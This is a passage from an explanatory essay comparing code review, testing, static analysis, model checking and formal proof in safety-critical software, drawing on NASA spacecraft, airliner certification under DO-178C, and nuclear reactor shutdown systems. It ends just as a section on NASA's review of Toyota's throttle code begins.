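NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which wrote the code, could not review all of it in the traditional way. Reviewers find far fewer flaws once a session goes beyond a few hundred lines. At 300 lines a session, a million lines would take more than 3,000 sessions, and JPL had a few million lines to review. An experienced reviewer can see that a design won't work, but soon tires of checking whether every variable has a value before the program uses it, which a static analysis tool can do every night.

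JPL therefore gave the repetitive work to tools. It studied software problems on earlier missions and drew up a list of coding rules that a tool could check, with at most 31 for flight code. One rule required every loop to have a limit on its repetitions that a tool could confirm from the source code. Another required programmers to include many assertions, which are small checks that an expected condition is true. JPL left these switched on in flight, and by default a failed assertion put the spacecraft into a safe state until engineers had worked out the cause.

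Four static analysis tools checked the whole program every night. Their reports overlapped surprisingly little, so a team using only one tool would have missed much of what the others found.

When a tool warned, for example, that a variable might not have a value yet, the warning appeared beside the relevant line in a shared review program before any human reviewer opened the file. Reviewers then added their own comments. The programmer in charge of that code had to answer each comment, whether from a person or a tool, with "agree", "disagree" or "discuss". If the programmer agreed, the code changed without further discussion, while any comment the programmer disagreed with went to a meeting at the end of the review, where the group could insist on a fix.

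Between 2008 and 2012, JPL held 145 such reviews, which dealt with about 10,000 comments from people and 30,000 reports from tools. About 84 per cent of these comments and reports led to a change in the code, and the rates for people and tools differed by less than two percentage points. Programmers disagreed with 12.3 per cent and were overruled at the final meeting in a third of those cases.

These numbers are evidence against the common complaint that static analysis produces too many false alarms. They are weaker evidence that it improves safety, because a change might correct a fatal mistake or only bring a harmless line into agreement with a rule. Roughly 34,000 comments led to changes, and nobody knows how many of those changes prevented a failure.

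### Faults that depend on timing

Some faults are very hard to find by either reading or ordinary testing. Curiosity's software ran 120 tasks in parallel, and the operating system switched between them at moments that no programmer could predict. If two tasks each add one to a counter at five, and both read the five before either writes its answer, both write six, and the counter ends at six instead of seven. Programmers call this a race condition. It may not occur in a thousand tests, because it happens only when the system switches tasks between one task's read and its write.

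Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and three such tasks in more than five trillion. A model checker systematically searches these orders for one that breaks a property the engineer has stated, such as "the tasks never all wait for each other". If it finds one, it gives the exact sequence of steps.

JPL applied a model checker called Spin to some of Curiosity's most critical software, including the part that selects which of the rover's two computers takes control at start-up. The checks revealed several weaknesses, which the team removed before launch. JPL has also used Spin on other spacecraft and on Toyota's throttle software.

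Reading this kind of code is an unreliable way to find errors, even when experts do it slowly. Computer scientists once published a method for letting several tasks share a queue, with a four-page summary of a proof that it worked. A few years later, a student tried to reproduce the proof with a theorem prover, software that checks every step, and found that both the proof and the method were wrong. The work reportedly took several months. A model checker later exposed the flaws in less than two days, and most of that time went into describing the method in a language the tool could use.

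### NASA's experiment with four teams

*Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*, by Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, describes a direct comparison of these techniques at NASA's Ames Research Center. The researchers translated the core of a program that carried out plans for an experimental rover, such as "drive, then wait, then drive again", into about 7,300 lines of Java. They then put back bugs that the original developers had found and fixed, ten of which were usable. Some were deadlocks, in which tasks wait for each other forever, or race conditions, and the rest made the rover carry out its plan incorrectly.

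Four two-person teams had 16 hours to examine each of three versions. One team used ordinary testing, and another used a model checker. A third used runtime analysis, which runs the program once and examines a record of the run for errors that could have occurred if the tasks had taken turns differently. The fourth used a static analysis tool on a separate C version with different bugs, so Brat and colleagues did not compare its score with the others.

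The testers did worse than the model-checking team on every kind of planted bug. All three comparable teams found a simple deadlock. The testers missed a subtler one that the other two found, and only the model-checking team found the most complex. The testers also missed the race condition, as one would expect. More surprisingly, they missed two bugs that appeared when the rover received a badly formed plan. They were deliberately writing bad plans, but had not worked through the possible mistakes systematically.

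The runtime analysis team did best on the bugs in plan execution, but it often worked much as the testers did, by running the rover and comparing what it did with what it should have done. One team member also read the code closely enough to understand it about as well as the developer, and found errors by inspection. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the team's success came from the tools.

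The static analysis team had a harder time. Some runs of its tool took eight hours or more, and the tool flagged so many possible errors that the team missed some obvious real ones and reported many false ones. But sorting through the warnings made the team read the code carefully, and they found four errors of a kind the tool was not designed to detect.

These results leave out 18 bugs that the teams reported but nobody had planted. Brat and colleagues excluded them because they could not tell how many were separate faults and how many were different symptoms of the same fault. The model-checking team found only two of them, while the testers and the runtime analysis team found many, with little overlap. If most were separate faults, testing performed considerably better than the planted bugs suggest.

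Each team had only two people, so differences in skill could also explain much of the result. One member of the model-checking team had helped to develop the tool, and some of the experimenters had built tools that were being tested. But the developers had already caught all the planted bugs, which probably favoured traditional testing. Brat and colleagues warn against generalising. The result on timing faults is the easiest to believe, because a test tries only one order of events and the other tools consider many.

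### Starliner and NASA's present rules

None of these tools would help much if two systems each worked as intended but were built on incompatible assumptions about each other. Boeing's Starliner capsule had this problem on its uncrewed first flight to orbit in December 2019. During the countdown, the capsule read the time from its rocket before the rocket had set its mission clock, so the capsule's clock was about 11 hours off. After separating from the rocket, Starliner missed the engine burn needed to reach the right orbit, wasted fuel, and never got to the International Space Station.

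Boeing had tested the mission in separate stages. Its launch test ended when the capsule left the rocket, just before the point where the missed burn was due. One continuous test would probably have revealed the error, whereas someone reading the capsule's code would have had to know when the rocket set its clock. During the flight, engineers found a second fault, which could have made the discarded service module hit the capsule, and they corrected it before re-entry. NASA concluded that Boeing's software checks should or could have caught the mistakes at many points.

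NASA's software rules, NPR 7150.2D, now require both testing and code analysis. Tests of safety-critical code must achieve full structural coverage by a strict measure called MC/DC, which means showing that each condition in a decision can affect the result by itself. Projects must also use static analysis tools, and must keep each safety-critical component below a set level of complexity or justify the exception. The rules require people to review the requirements and test procedures, but they require code review only as far as the project's own plans provide for it, so each project decides how much of its code people read line by line.

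## Airliner software: tests, reviews and proofs

Airliner manufacturers have less freedom than NASA's projects to decide how much of their code is read by people. They normally get their software approved by following DO-178C, a standard that the industry and its regulators wrote together. DO-178C replaced the 1992 standard DO-178B in late 2011 but left its core largely unchanged, so evidence about one mostly applies to the other.

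Engineers first assign each program a level based on how much harm its failure could do. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a guide for developers and regulators, explains what the tests must cover at each level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: could prevent safe flight and landing | All requirements, and the separate effect of every condition in every decision |
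| B | Hazardous | All requirements, and every decision both ways |
| C | Major | All requirements, and every statement |
| D | Minor, such as slightly more work for the crew | High-level requirements only |
| E | None | Nothing |

### Who reads the code

Developers start from what the aircraft needs and write high-level requirements for the software. They break these down into low-level requirements that are detailed enough to program from, such as setting one value to twice another. Programmers then write the source code, and a compiler translates it into the executable program that runs on the aircraft.

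At every step, reviewers compare the new work with the work it came from. They check, for example, that the source code complies with the low-level requirements and follows the coding rules. Testers then run the executable program on normal and abnormal inputs chosen from both sets of requirements. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, an account of practice at Airbus by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, explains that engineers use reviews and analyses for all the checks on requirements, design and source code, and tests for the executable program. People therefore read airliner code routinely, so NASA is not a rare exception, contrary to the argument for testing.

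Developers also keep a trace, a record that links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They use it to find requirements that somebody forgot to implement, and code that is linked to no requirement and so may do something nobody asked for. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, describes this trace as one of the foundations of aviation safety and says that many machine-learned systems lack it.

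A project can spend up to seven times as much on checking its software as on the rest of development, according to *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013).

The manufacturer and its suppliers do most of the code reading. At levels A and B, someone other than the programmer has to check the source code against the low-level requirements. Regulators work mainly from the developer's records. Wiels, in *Formal Methods in Aerospace*, describes certification as a negotiation between the manufacturer and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or its European counterpart, EASA, that continues throughout development. The tutorial by Hayhurst and colleagues takes an assessor through the developer's plans, test cases, review checklists, results and explanations of failed tests. It also teaches assessors to check a coverage claim by hand: they redraw source code as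 a logic diagram and follow the tests through it. For a large program, this would be practical only on samples of the code.

### Four tests instead of eight

Tests chosen from the requirements may not run every part of the program, so developers measure structural coverage during the tests to find code that never runs. They then have to find out why it didn't run. They may have forgotten a test or a requirement, or the code may be dead, meaning that no input can reach it. They are not allowed to fill the gap with a test written from the code, because the expected answer would then come from the code being tested.

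Level A requires the standard's strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which NASA also uses for its safety-critical code. In an invented example, an airliner's pilot may use reverse thrust if the left landing gear is compressed (A) and the right one is too (B), or if the wheels are spinning (C). The program has to evaluate "(A and B) or C", and four tests are enough to achieve MC/DC.

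| Test | A | B | C | Right answer | Mistake that only this test reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes | The program looks only at C |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no | The program ignores A |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no | The program ignores B |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes | The program ignores C |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the right answer changes, so A can affect the result by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 show it for C. Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy level B's measure, since they produce one yes and one no, but a program that ignored B or C would pass both.

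Three conditions have eight combinations, and the four left out of the table would add no evidence about whether each condition matters. In general, n conditions need at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, compared with 2ⁿ for every combination. For 36 conditions, testing every combination would take almost 22 years at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC might need only 37 tests. Decisions this large are rare. Hayhurst and colleagues report that, of about 20,000 logical expressions in five airborne systems, two had 36 conditions or more and 81 per cent had only one.

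### What full coverage misses

Skipping combinations can hide a serious mistake. Suppose the programmer allows reverse thrust when both gears are compressed or the wheels are spinning, but mistakenly refuses it when the gears are compressed and the wheels are spinning, as on a normal landing. The program passes all four tests, yet the pilot gets no reverse thrust on a normal landing. Any sensible test of the requirement would include a normal landing, which is why developers are supposed to write tests from the requirements first and then use coverage to judge them.

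Tests that achieve full coverage can also miss a wrong numerical limit. If a program must switch something on above an altitude of 2,500, tests at 25 and 32,000 satisfy MC/DC, but a program that switched at 10,000 would also pass them. Hayhurst and colleagues therefore recommend testing just below the limit, exactly at it and just above it.

Coverage also cannot reveal missing code. If the requirements also say to refuse reverse thrust when the reverser is damaged, and the programmer forgets to implement this, there is no line for the tests to execute, so coverage remains complete. A test of that requirement would catch the omission, and so would a reviewer tracing the requirements to the code. If nobody wrote the requirement, the tests, the review and the coverage measure would probably all miss the omission.

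### Does MC/DC find faults?

Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, report an industry survey in which many developers called MC/DC difficult to achieve and exorbitantly expensive. The computer scientist Daniel Jackson wrote in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) that studies had not yet established that it brought any benefit.

Evidence is scarce because companies rarely publish details of their testing. *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion* (2000) describes how Dupuy and Leveson tested about 6,000 lines of control software for HETE-2, a small scientific satellite built at MIT. They checked the software against its specification, measured the coverage, and wrote more tests to fill the gaps. Most of the new tests found nothing wrong, but a few exposed errors that the earlier tests had missed.

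One of these errors concerned the satellite's four solar paddles. An early version of the program recorded the state of all four as a single number, 0 for stowed and 1 for deployed. Programmers later gave each paddle its own bit, so "all deployed" became 15, but one decision in the program still tested for 1. Once the paddles opened, the program would have used the wrong figures for the satellite's mass distribution. The simulations had not revealed the error because the right and wrong figures were similar.

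Dupuy and Leveson concluded that the extra tests were worthwhile, although the coverage work took about 40 per cent of all testing time. They did not measure what spending the same time reading the code would have achieved. The study is also weak evidence for preferring MC/DC to a less demanding measure. Only 11 per cent of the program's decisions had more than one condition, and for the rest MC/DC is the same as level B's decision coverage. One problem was found only because of MC/DC, and it would have done no damage.

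Developers can also meet the measure while losing much of its value. Suppose the programmer splits the reverse-thrust rule into two statements:

```
on_ground = A and B
allow_reverse = on_ground or C
```

The program does what it did before, but tests 1, 2 and 4 now achieve MC/DC for each statement. Test 3 is no longer necessary, even though it was the only one that would catch a program that ignored B.

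*The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* (Gay, Rajan and colleagues, 2016) measured this effect by planting faults in four real avionics systems. The versions with long decisions needed about two to 17 times as many tests as the versions with short ones. On the long-decision versions, tests designed for short decisions found 18 to 99 per cent fewer faults than tests designed for long ones. The paper recommends measuring coverage on a version with long decisions, whichever version the aircraft uses. Planted faults may differ from the ones programmers make, but the results show that "100 per cent MC/DC" can mean very different amounts of testing.

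The usual reply to critics is the safety record. Moy and colleagues wrote in 2013 that, since DO-178B appeared in 1992, nobody had died because software failed to carry out its requirements. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014) reports that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that no loss of an aircraft carrying passengers had been attributed to software failure. But it also says that even level A software is far from free of faults. In 2026, for instance, the FAA was investigating a fault in some Boeing 737 MAX jets that could disconnect automatic flight guidance during an aborted landing, as CBS News reported in *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*.

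This record is impressive, especially since nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours. But it results from the whole process, including the reviews, the tests, the engineers' experience and the industry's caution, so we can't tell from it how much MC/DC contributed.

### Where Airbus replaced tests with proof

Airbus began to move proof tools from research into its development teams only in 2001, and it has used them to replace tests for only some of its software. This contradicts a story, probably apocryphal, that software engineers told in the late 1980s and that Vice repeats. In the story, Airbus proved all of its flight software correct, while Boeing reviewed and tested its own and made the programmers fly on the first test flights.

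*Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software*, by Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, describes how Airbus replaced unit tests with "unit proof" for a critical program on the A380. In a unit test, an engineer runs one small function on its own. Airbus later used unit proof for parts of the software on the A350 airliner and the A400M military transport.

For each function, an engineer writes a contract in formal logic that specifies which inputs the function may receive and what must be true of its output. Tony Hoare introduced this idea in 1969. For the car-braking program, the contract might allow any gap up to 500 metres and any speeds up to 100 metres per second, and require the output to be yes if and only if the car would otherwise hit the one ahead within three seconds.

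Once a programmer has written the function, a tool works backwards through it from the required result. If a value must be below 100 after the program doubles it, it must have been below 50 before. At the start of the function, the tool has a list of conditions that the inputs must meet, and it tries to prove that every permitted input meets them. If it fails, an engineer investigates whether the code is wrong or the tool needs help with the proof.

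Airbus introduced unit proof while DO-178B still called for tests, so it had to persuade regulators to accept an alternative. They needed to know whether the engineers had stated enough properties, since a proof covers only the properties it is about. DO-333, the supplement on formal methods that came with DO-178C, now permits the substitution and replaces structural coverage with four conditions. Developers must:

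- prove every requirement, and justify the assumptions behind each proof, such as the range of values a sensor can send;
- show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition;
- show that no output depends on an input that it should not depend on;
- look for code that serves no requirement.

Tests can expose unnecessary code because it never runs during them, but a proof may succeed even if the program contains such code. No practical proof tool can find all of it without raising far too many false alarms, so DO-333 requires developers to look for it by review or some other analysis. Airbus has given up unit tests, so an independent reviewer also reads the source code to find unnecessary code.

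Airbus must also show that the compiler preserved the properties the engineers proved, because the proofs are about the source code and the aircraft runs the executable. The proof tool needs approval too. Souyris and colleagues explain that developers get this approval by running the tool on representative cases and checking the results, so confidence in the proofs rests partly on tests.

Even with these extra steps, Moy and colleagues report that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because engineers could easily repeat it when the program changed. But unit proof applies to one function at a time. Airbus writes its high-level requirements in ordinary language, so a tool cannot prove that the software meets them, and Airbus still tests whether the functions work together. It also tests the software on the real computers, partly because those tests find defects in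 the hardware, which is often as new as the software.

Other tools can analyse a whole program, but only for simpler properties. Astrée, which Airbus was preparing to adopt when Souyris and colleagues wrote their paper, can handle 500,000 lines of code and prove that no input will make the program divide by zero or compute a number outside the range it can store. It would have found the braking program's first fault, but not the fact that the radar's readings were in feet.

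Dassault Aviation, which makes business jets, replaced manual reasoning about its flight-control software with automated proof. Its engineers had to show that abnormal inputs could not break several hundred assumptions in the software. They had been doing this by hand because they thought that tests would be costly and inconclusive. In trials, one analysis tool proved about 85 per cent of the assumptions, and the engineers used a second tool for the rest.

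### MCAS and the faulty requirement

All these methods compare a program with its requirements. The computer scientist John Rushby writes in *Scientific Certification* that DO-178B is about correctness, not safety. Other engineers are supposed to analyse the aircraft as a whole to make sure that a correct program will also be safe.

That analysis failed for the Boeing 737 MAX. The new position of the engines tended to push the aircraft's nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS pushed it down. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, the sensor reading was falsely high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

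*Software is infrastructure* (2025) attributes the problem to Boeing's design rather than to a coding error as such. Boeing had underestimated the danger and designed a system that could work against the pilots if a single sensor failed. A reviewer comparing the code with that design would have found that they matched. A tester who fed in a high sensor reading would have recorded a pass, because the nose would have gone down as required.

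More rigorous testing of the same kind would not have helped. According to *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* (2020), the software was reportedly rated level B. Level A would have added MC/DC, but the tests would still have come from the same requirements. The paper argues that the level B rating should have been a warning. If an MCAS malfunction could be hazardous, MCAS was more dangerous than the problem it was meant to solve, and a sound design would have needed only level C or lower.

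*A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair* (2020) claims that no amount of classical software testing could have prevented the flaw without some way of searching for possible failures. That is true of tests drawn from the requirements, but a simulator session with a failed sensor and an unprepared crew might well have exposed the danger, much as training sessions exposed errors in the Shuttle's software. Formal methods might also have helped if someone had asked for proof that no single sensor failure could repeatedly force the nose down. Both approaches required someone to think of the sensor failing and take the consequences seriously.

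Mistakes in requirements can kill passengers just as mistakes in code can. It may still be true that nobody has died from software that failed to meet its requirements, but this account of the safety record excludes by definition the deaths in the MCAS crashes and the Warsaw accident of 1993.

### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched and dropped 100 feet. Twenty-two people were hurt, according to FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding*. Airbus then told airlines to modify about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service, as the Greek news site Reporter.gr reported in *Συναγερμός για 6.000 Airbus λόγω ευπάθειας στο λογισμικό ελέγχου*.

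Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data used by the flight controls. The affected computer turns the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces. About two-thirds of the aircraft needed only a return to an earlier version of the software, which took around two hours, but hundreds of others might need new hardware. Reporter.gr's *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα* adds that Thales, which makes the computer, said the computer met Airbus's specifications and that Thales was not responsible for the software at fault.

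If going back to the old version solves the problem, the newer one presumably handled corrupted data less well. If the requirements called for a protection that programmers left out or weakened, a reviewer comparing the two versions or a tester who deliberately corrupted the data could have noticed. If the requirements never mentioned that kind of corruption, the new version could have passed every review and test that DO-178C demands, as MCAS could have.

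## Reactor shutdown software at Sizewell B and Darlington

The software that shuts down a nuclear reactor monitors readings such as coolant pressure and neutron levels but acts only in an emergency, so testers can simulate far more emergencies than the reactor will ever have. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, engineers ran random tests on the shutdown software for Sizewell B in England and Darlington in Canada. Specialists also analysed the code in far more detail than usual.

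### Sizewell B: analysis before the licence, statistics after it

Sizewell B's primary protection system contained about 100,000 lines of code. According to an October 1991 government answer in the UK Parliament's *Sizewell B*, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate would not let the operator, Nuclear Electric, use the software without an acceptable safety case. It wanted evidence of excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from prototype to production.

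Analysts examined the source code with MALPAS, a British static analysis tool that can compare a program with a mathematical specification. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) describes this analysis as the largest of its type ever attempted. But the analysts could not verify some of the more complex code.

The tests before licensing were intensive but did not follow the operational profile, so nobody could convert the results into a probability of failure on demand. Experts had to use judgement to weigh the tests, the analysis and the quality of the development work. They agreed that the evidence did not support the original target of one failure in 10,000 demands (10⁻⁴), but did support one in 1,000 (10⁻³). A re-examination of the safety case for the whole station showed that the weaker figure was enough.

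*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a planned statistical test at an unnamed reactor whose details match those of Sizewell B. The operator volunteered, separately from the licensing process, to demonstrate a probability of failure on demand of no more than 10⁻³. The system would have to handle 5,000 simulated demands correctly, without a single failure. Under the failure-free test rule, 4,603 demands would have been enough for 99 per cent confidence.

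Each demand was a sequence of sensor readings from an emergency in which the system had to shut the reactor down and keep it safe. The operator already had a simulator that could produce these sequences. The operator and the regulator both accepted that the simulated demands would match real ones statistically, and that someone could judge each response correctly. The demands could also count as independent tests, because the system probably retains nothing from a previous demand after it restarts.

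The plan left open what to do if the system failed. The regulator would insist on a repair, but giving the repaired program the same test again would ignore the earlier failure. Littlewood and Wright addressed this with their rule for keeping failures in the record. Under its milder version, a failure on the 1,000th demand would require another 5,635 successful demands after the repair. A failure on the 4,602nd would require only 2,033 more, because the system would already have had a long run of successes.

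Littlewood later said that testers had run about 46,000 demands at Sizewell B, enough to support even a figure of 10⁻⁴. He does not describe the results in detail. If the system passed, the tests supported the figure that the experts had earlier thought too ambitious. However, the tests came too late to influence the licence.

### A simpler system in reserve

A failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand was enough for Sizewell B's primary system because it had a much simpler backup that used wired circuits instead of software. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the target for the station's whole protection system was 10⁻⁷, or one failure in ten million demands. Nobody could have tested a single program to that level at the time.

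If the two systems failed independently, a primary system at 10⁻³ and a backup at 10⁻⁴ would reach the target together. But the experiments with several versions of one program give little reason to assume independence. Littlewood therefore proposed an argument that doesn't require independent failures. He assumed that if the backup has any design fault at all, it fails on exactly the demands that defeat the primary system. The station is then unprotected only if the primary system fails and the backup has a fault:

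P(both fail) = P(primary fails) × P(backup has a fault)

If the primary system has a 10⁻⁴ probability of failing on demand and there is a 1 per cent chance that the backup has a fault, the probability that both fail is 10⁻⁶. Testing the pair directly to that level would take about 4.6 million demands, whereas testing the primary system alone to 10⁻⁴ takes 46,000. Code analysis, or its equivalent for a circuit, justifies the 99 per cent confidence that the backup is faultless. With the 10⁻³ that the experts accepted for the primary system at Sizewell B, the same backup would give only 10⁻⁵. Reaching 10⁻⁷ with that primary system would take 99.99 per cent confidence in the backup, which would be very hard to justify.

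The formula still assumes that the primary system is no more likely to fail if the backup has a fault. This is easier to believe than that the two systems fail independently, but it could be false if the designers of both systems misunderstood the reactor's behaviour in the same way. The argument also works only if the backup is simple enough for engineers to believe that it may be faultless.

### Why Darlington's regulator withheld approval

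At Darlington, near Toronto, software determined when both shutdown systems would act. One dropped neutron-absorbing rods into the reactor core, and the other injected a liquid that absorbs neutrons. The two systems used different computers and programming languages, and each had to be available more than 99.9% of the time.

The programs were small. Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993) received several conflicting line counts for *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*, so they asked for one that separated instructions from comments. By that count, the first system had about 22,000 lines, of which only 2,547 were executable.

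Even so, the Atomic Energy Control Board, Canada's nuclear regulator, was not satisfied that the shutdown programs were safe. In its audits, it found that the developers had started coding before issuing a specification and had not always followed their own plan. In 1987 the board hired David Parnas, a computer scientist, who concluded that the documents were too poor for anyone to review the code properly. He recommended restructuring the programs by "information hiding", a way of dividing software into parts that engineers can change or check separately. Ontario Hydro, the station's owner, refused, arguing that the code had a good history and that rewriting it would create new dangers.

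The software had already been tested extensively, but the regulator did not think tests could show that it was correct. Kurt Asmis, who was responsible for the regulator's decisions on such software, explains in *Inspection of Safety Critical Software* that correct answers on two inputs do not guarantee a correct answer on one between them. The National Research Council's committee gives the same reason. By January 1989 the two sides were at an impasse, and Parnas proposed checking the existing code against tables.

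### Checking code against tables

One team rewrote the requirements as mathematical tables. Another worked from the code and made a table for each subprogram that gave its outputs in terms of its inputs, without the intermediate steps. A third team compared the two sets of tables. *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) adds that the teams then presented the results to the regulator at a meeting led by an independent consultant.

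Suppose, in an invented example, that a program must shut down the reactor when pressure reaches 10 units and cancel the signal only when it falls below 9. The programmer writes "greater than 10" instead of "10 or more". The tables would differ in one row:

| Pressure | Required signal | Signal the code gives |
|---|---|---|
| Below 9 | Off | Off |
| 9 or more, but below 10 | Same as before | Same as before |
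| Exactly 10 | On | Same as before |
| Above 10 | On | On |

Tests at 8, 9.5 and 12 would miss the mistake. An analyst making the tables has to account for every possible pressure, including exactly 10. Asmis thought ordinary line-by-line reading was prone to error and that the tables improved on it because they showed what a whole stretch of code did.

Participants disagree about what the check found at Darlington. Parnas told Craigen and colleagues that it revealed a major error, caused by an ambiguous document, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. *Document Driven Testing and Inspection* (Parnas, 2005) goes further and reports serious errors in Darlington programs that people had tested for years. It also mentions an unnamed nuclear plant where reviewers found 218 discrepancies after six years of careful testing. But Dominic Chan, who led the work on the requirements tables, recalled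 no major discrepancies, and Ontario Hydro maintained that nobody had found a safety problem.

Craigen and colleagues, who interviewed both sides, concluded that the check did find discrepancies and that engineers changed the code in the few cases where safety was at issue. This seems the most plausible account, since a discrepancy can be harmless, such as an extra calculation whose result the program never uses. A separate analysis of the code used Nancy Leveson's method, which works backwards from a dangerous outcome to its possible causes. It found no error that could create a hazard, but it led to 42 changes.

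Ontario Hydro introduced random testing, which Parnas had recommended, before the table check began. It added less than one might expect. Staff were checking the results by hand and were several months behind. When Parnas visited the station and asked to see the result of one test, he found a discrepancy they had not yet noticed.

The programs also ran continuously and remembered earlier readings, so a realistic test had to include the sequence of events before an emergency. Periodic restarts limit the length of that sequence, and Ontario Hydro adopted them to some extent. Craigen and colleagues do not report a failure probability from the random tests, and the regulator based its approval mainly on the table check.

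### Was the analysis worth its cost?

The table check took about 35 person-years and was done almost entirely by hand, with 25 to 30 people working on it at its peak. The specifications, code and proofs for each system filled 25 thick binders. Ontario Hydro received a licence for low-power operation in November 1989 and one for full power in February 1990. It had expected to save one million dollars by using computers. Craigen and colleagues estimate that problems with the shutdown software delayed the licence by at least two or three months, with interest costing 20 million Canadian dollars a month.

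Bill Kelly, a member of the checking team, argued against the exercise in *Parnas Tables*. He thought it had cost more than $30 million "with no increase in safety". In his view, the team had concentrated on whether the code met its requirements and ignored real risks in the compiler, the timing and the kernel, the basic software that the second system ran on. One module had 433 lines, of which 34 were executable, and its tables would have filled about 21 pages. The regulator still ordered Ontario Hydro to rewrite the software afterwards.

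Kelly's cost figure is uncertain. Craigen and colleagues put the total cost of the computer systems at 16 million Canadian dollars, a quarter of it for verification. Kelly's lower estimate of $18 million assumes that 60 people worked 60 hours a week for a year, about twice as many as others remembered. The complaint about what the tables left out is stronger, because the compiler needed a separate check, as with Airbus's proofs, and the tables could not show whether the program responded in time.

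Rick Hohendorf of Ontario Hydro, who led the team that made tables from the code, found the rules frustrating but the work valuable. In his experience, nobody outside a development group looked hard at its code, and making the tables forced people to do so. Parnas blamed much of the expense on Ontario Hydro's refusal to restructure the programs first. Craigen and colleagues thought tools could have automated much of the labour. They judged the check a success, but suspected that Ontario Hydro would have abandoned the software if it could easily have gone back to a hardware system.

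The order to rewrite the programs also makes more sense than Kelly allowed. Wassyng and colleagues explain that the regulator considered the software safe to run but feared that any change would require repeating the entire check. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Regulatory perspectives on software for nuclear applications* (2010) confirms that a rewrite using formal methods was a condition of full approval.

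As they developed the new version, engineers wrote tables for the requirements and design, then checked the design against the requirements and the code against the design. The regulator chose one part of the finished system, without telling the developers in advance, and followed it through every stage. Wassyng, who had worked on the original check, and his co-authors consider the new method much more effective. The rewritten version of the first system had 84 inputs and 27 outputs. Lawford and Wassyng argue that this creates too many combinations to test and too much detail for a reviewer to catch every mistake.

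### Two lines of evidence in Britain now

British practice still resembles what the inspectorate demanded at Sizewell B. MathWorks' *EDF Assesses Nuclear Plant Software Safety with Formal Methods Using Polyspace*, a software vendor's account of its customer's work, describes two lines of evidence. For the first, called production excellence, EDF has to show that the software meets international standards. For the second, people independent of the supplier carry out their own tests and analyses, which must include static analysis for software in the highest safety class.

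A second line of evidence may reveal faults that the first misses. If each had a 5 per cent chance of accepting a dangerous program, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept it one time in 400. But if both relied on the same faulty requirements, the second would add almost nothing. Littlewood warned in 2000 that experts often cannot tell how far such evidence overlaps.

Hinkley Point C, which EDF is building in south-west England, has to follow this approach. Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software at Hinkley Point* (2020) reports that the engineering firm Atkins would independently assess the reactor protection software before fuel loading. Atkins planned to use MALPAS, the tool used at Sizewell B, for what it called the largest formal proof yet completed with the tool.

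Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that the proposed British version of the EPR, the reactor design used at Hinkley Point C, needed a protection system that would fail no more than once in a billion demands. That target is a hundred times stricter than Sizewell B's, and demonstrating it by tests alone, at 99 per cent confidence, would take 4.6 billion demands without a failure. ONR, Britain's present nuclear regulator, has since commissioned a review of 52 documents from the nuclear and other high-risk industries to help improve its guidance on including software failures in risk calculations.

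## Toyota's throttle software: code read after the accidents

At Sizewell B and Darlington, regulators wanted the shutdown code analysed before they would license the reactors. But American carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve a model before it goes on sale. It can buy cars and test them, investigate complaints and order recalls, but by then people are driving the cars. The standards mostly concern what a car does, not how its software works. One limits how hard a driver should have to press the brake pedal to slow the car, and a carmaker can meet it without showing anyone its code.

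The claim that people accept safety-critical software because it passes tests is therefore more accurate for cars than for airliners or reactors. Outsiders read the code for Toyota's electronic throttle twice after the accidents, so the case shows what such tests can miss.

Toyota introduced the system on its 2002 Camry. Sensors measured the position of the accelerator pedal, and software calculated how far a motor should open the throttle, the valve that controls the engine's power by letting in air. Between 2005 and 2010 Toyota reported about 11 million hours of tests on individual software modules and 35 million miles of tests on whole systems. It also used a static analysis tool and reviewed some code by hand. Meanwhile, drivers complained that their cars had accelerated by themselves. NHTSA traced some cases to sticking pedals and floor mats that trapped the pedal. At Congress's request,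 it asked NASA whether the electronics could also be a cause.

### NASA's four months with the code

The results appeared in NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011). The engineers concentrated on the four-cylinder 2005 Camry, whose engine software had more than 280,000 lines of code. They studied the software from April to August 2010 in offices that Toyota controlled.

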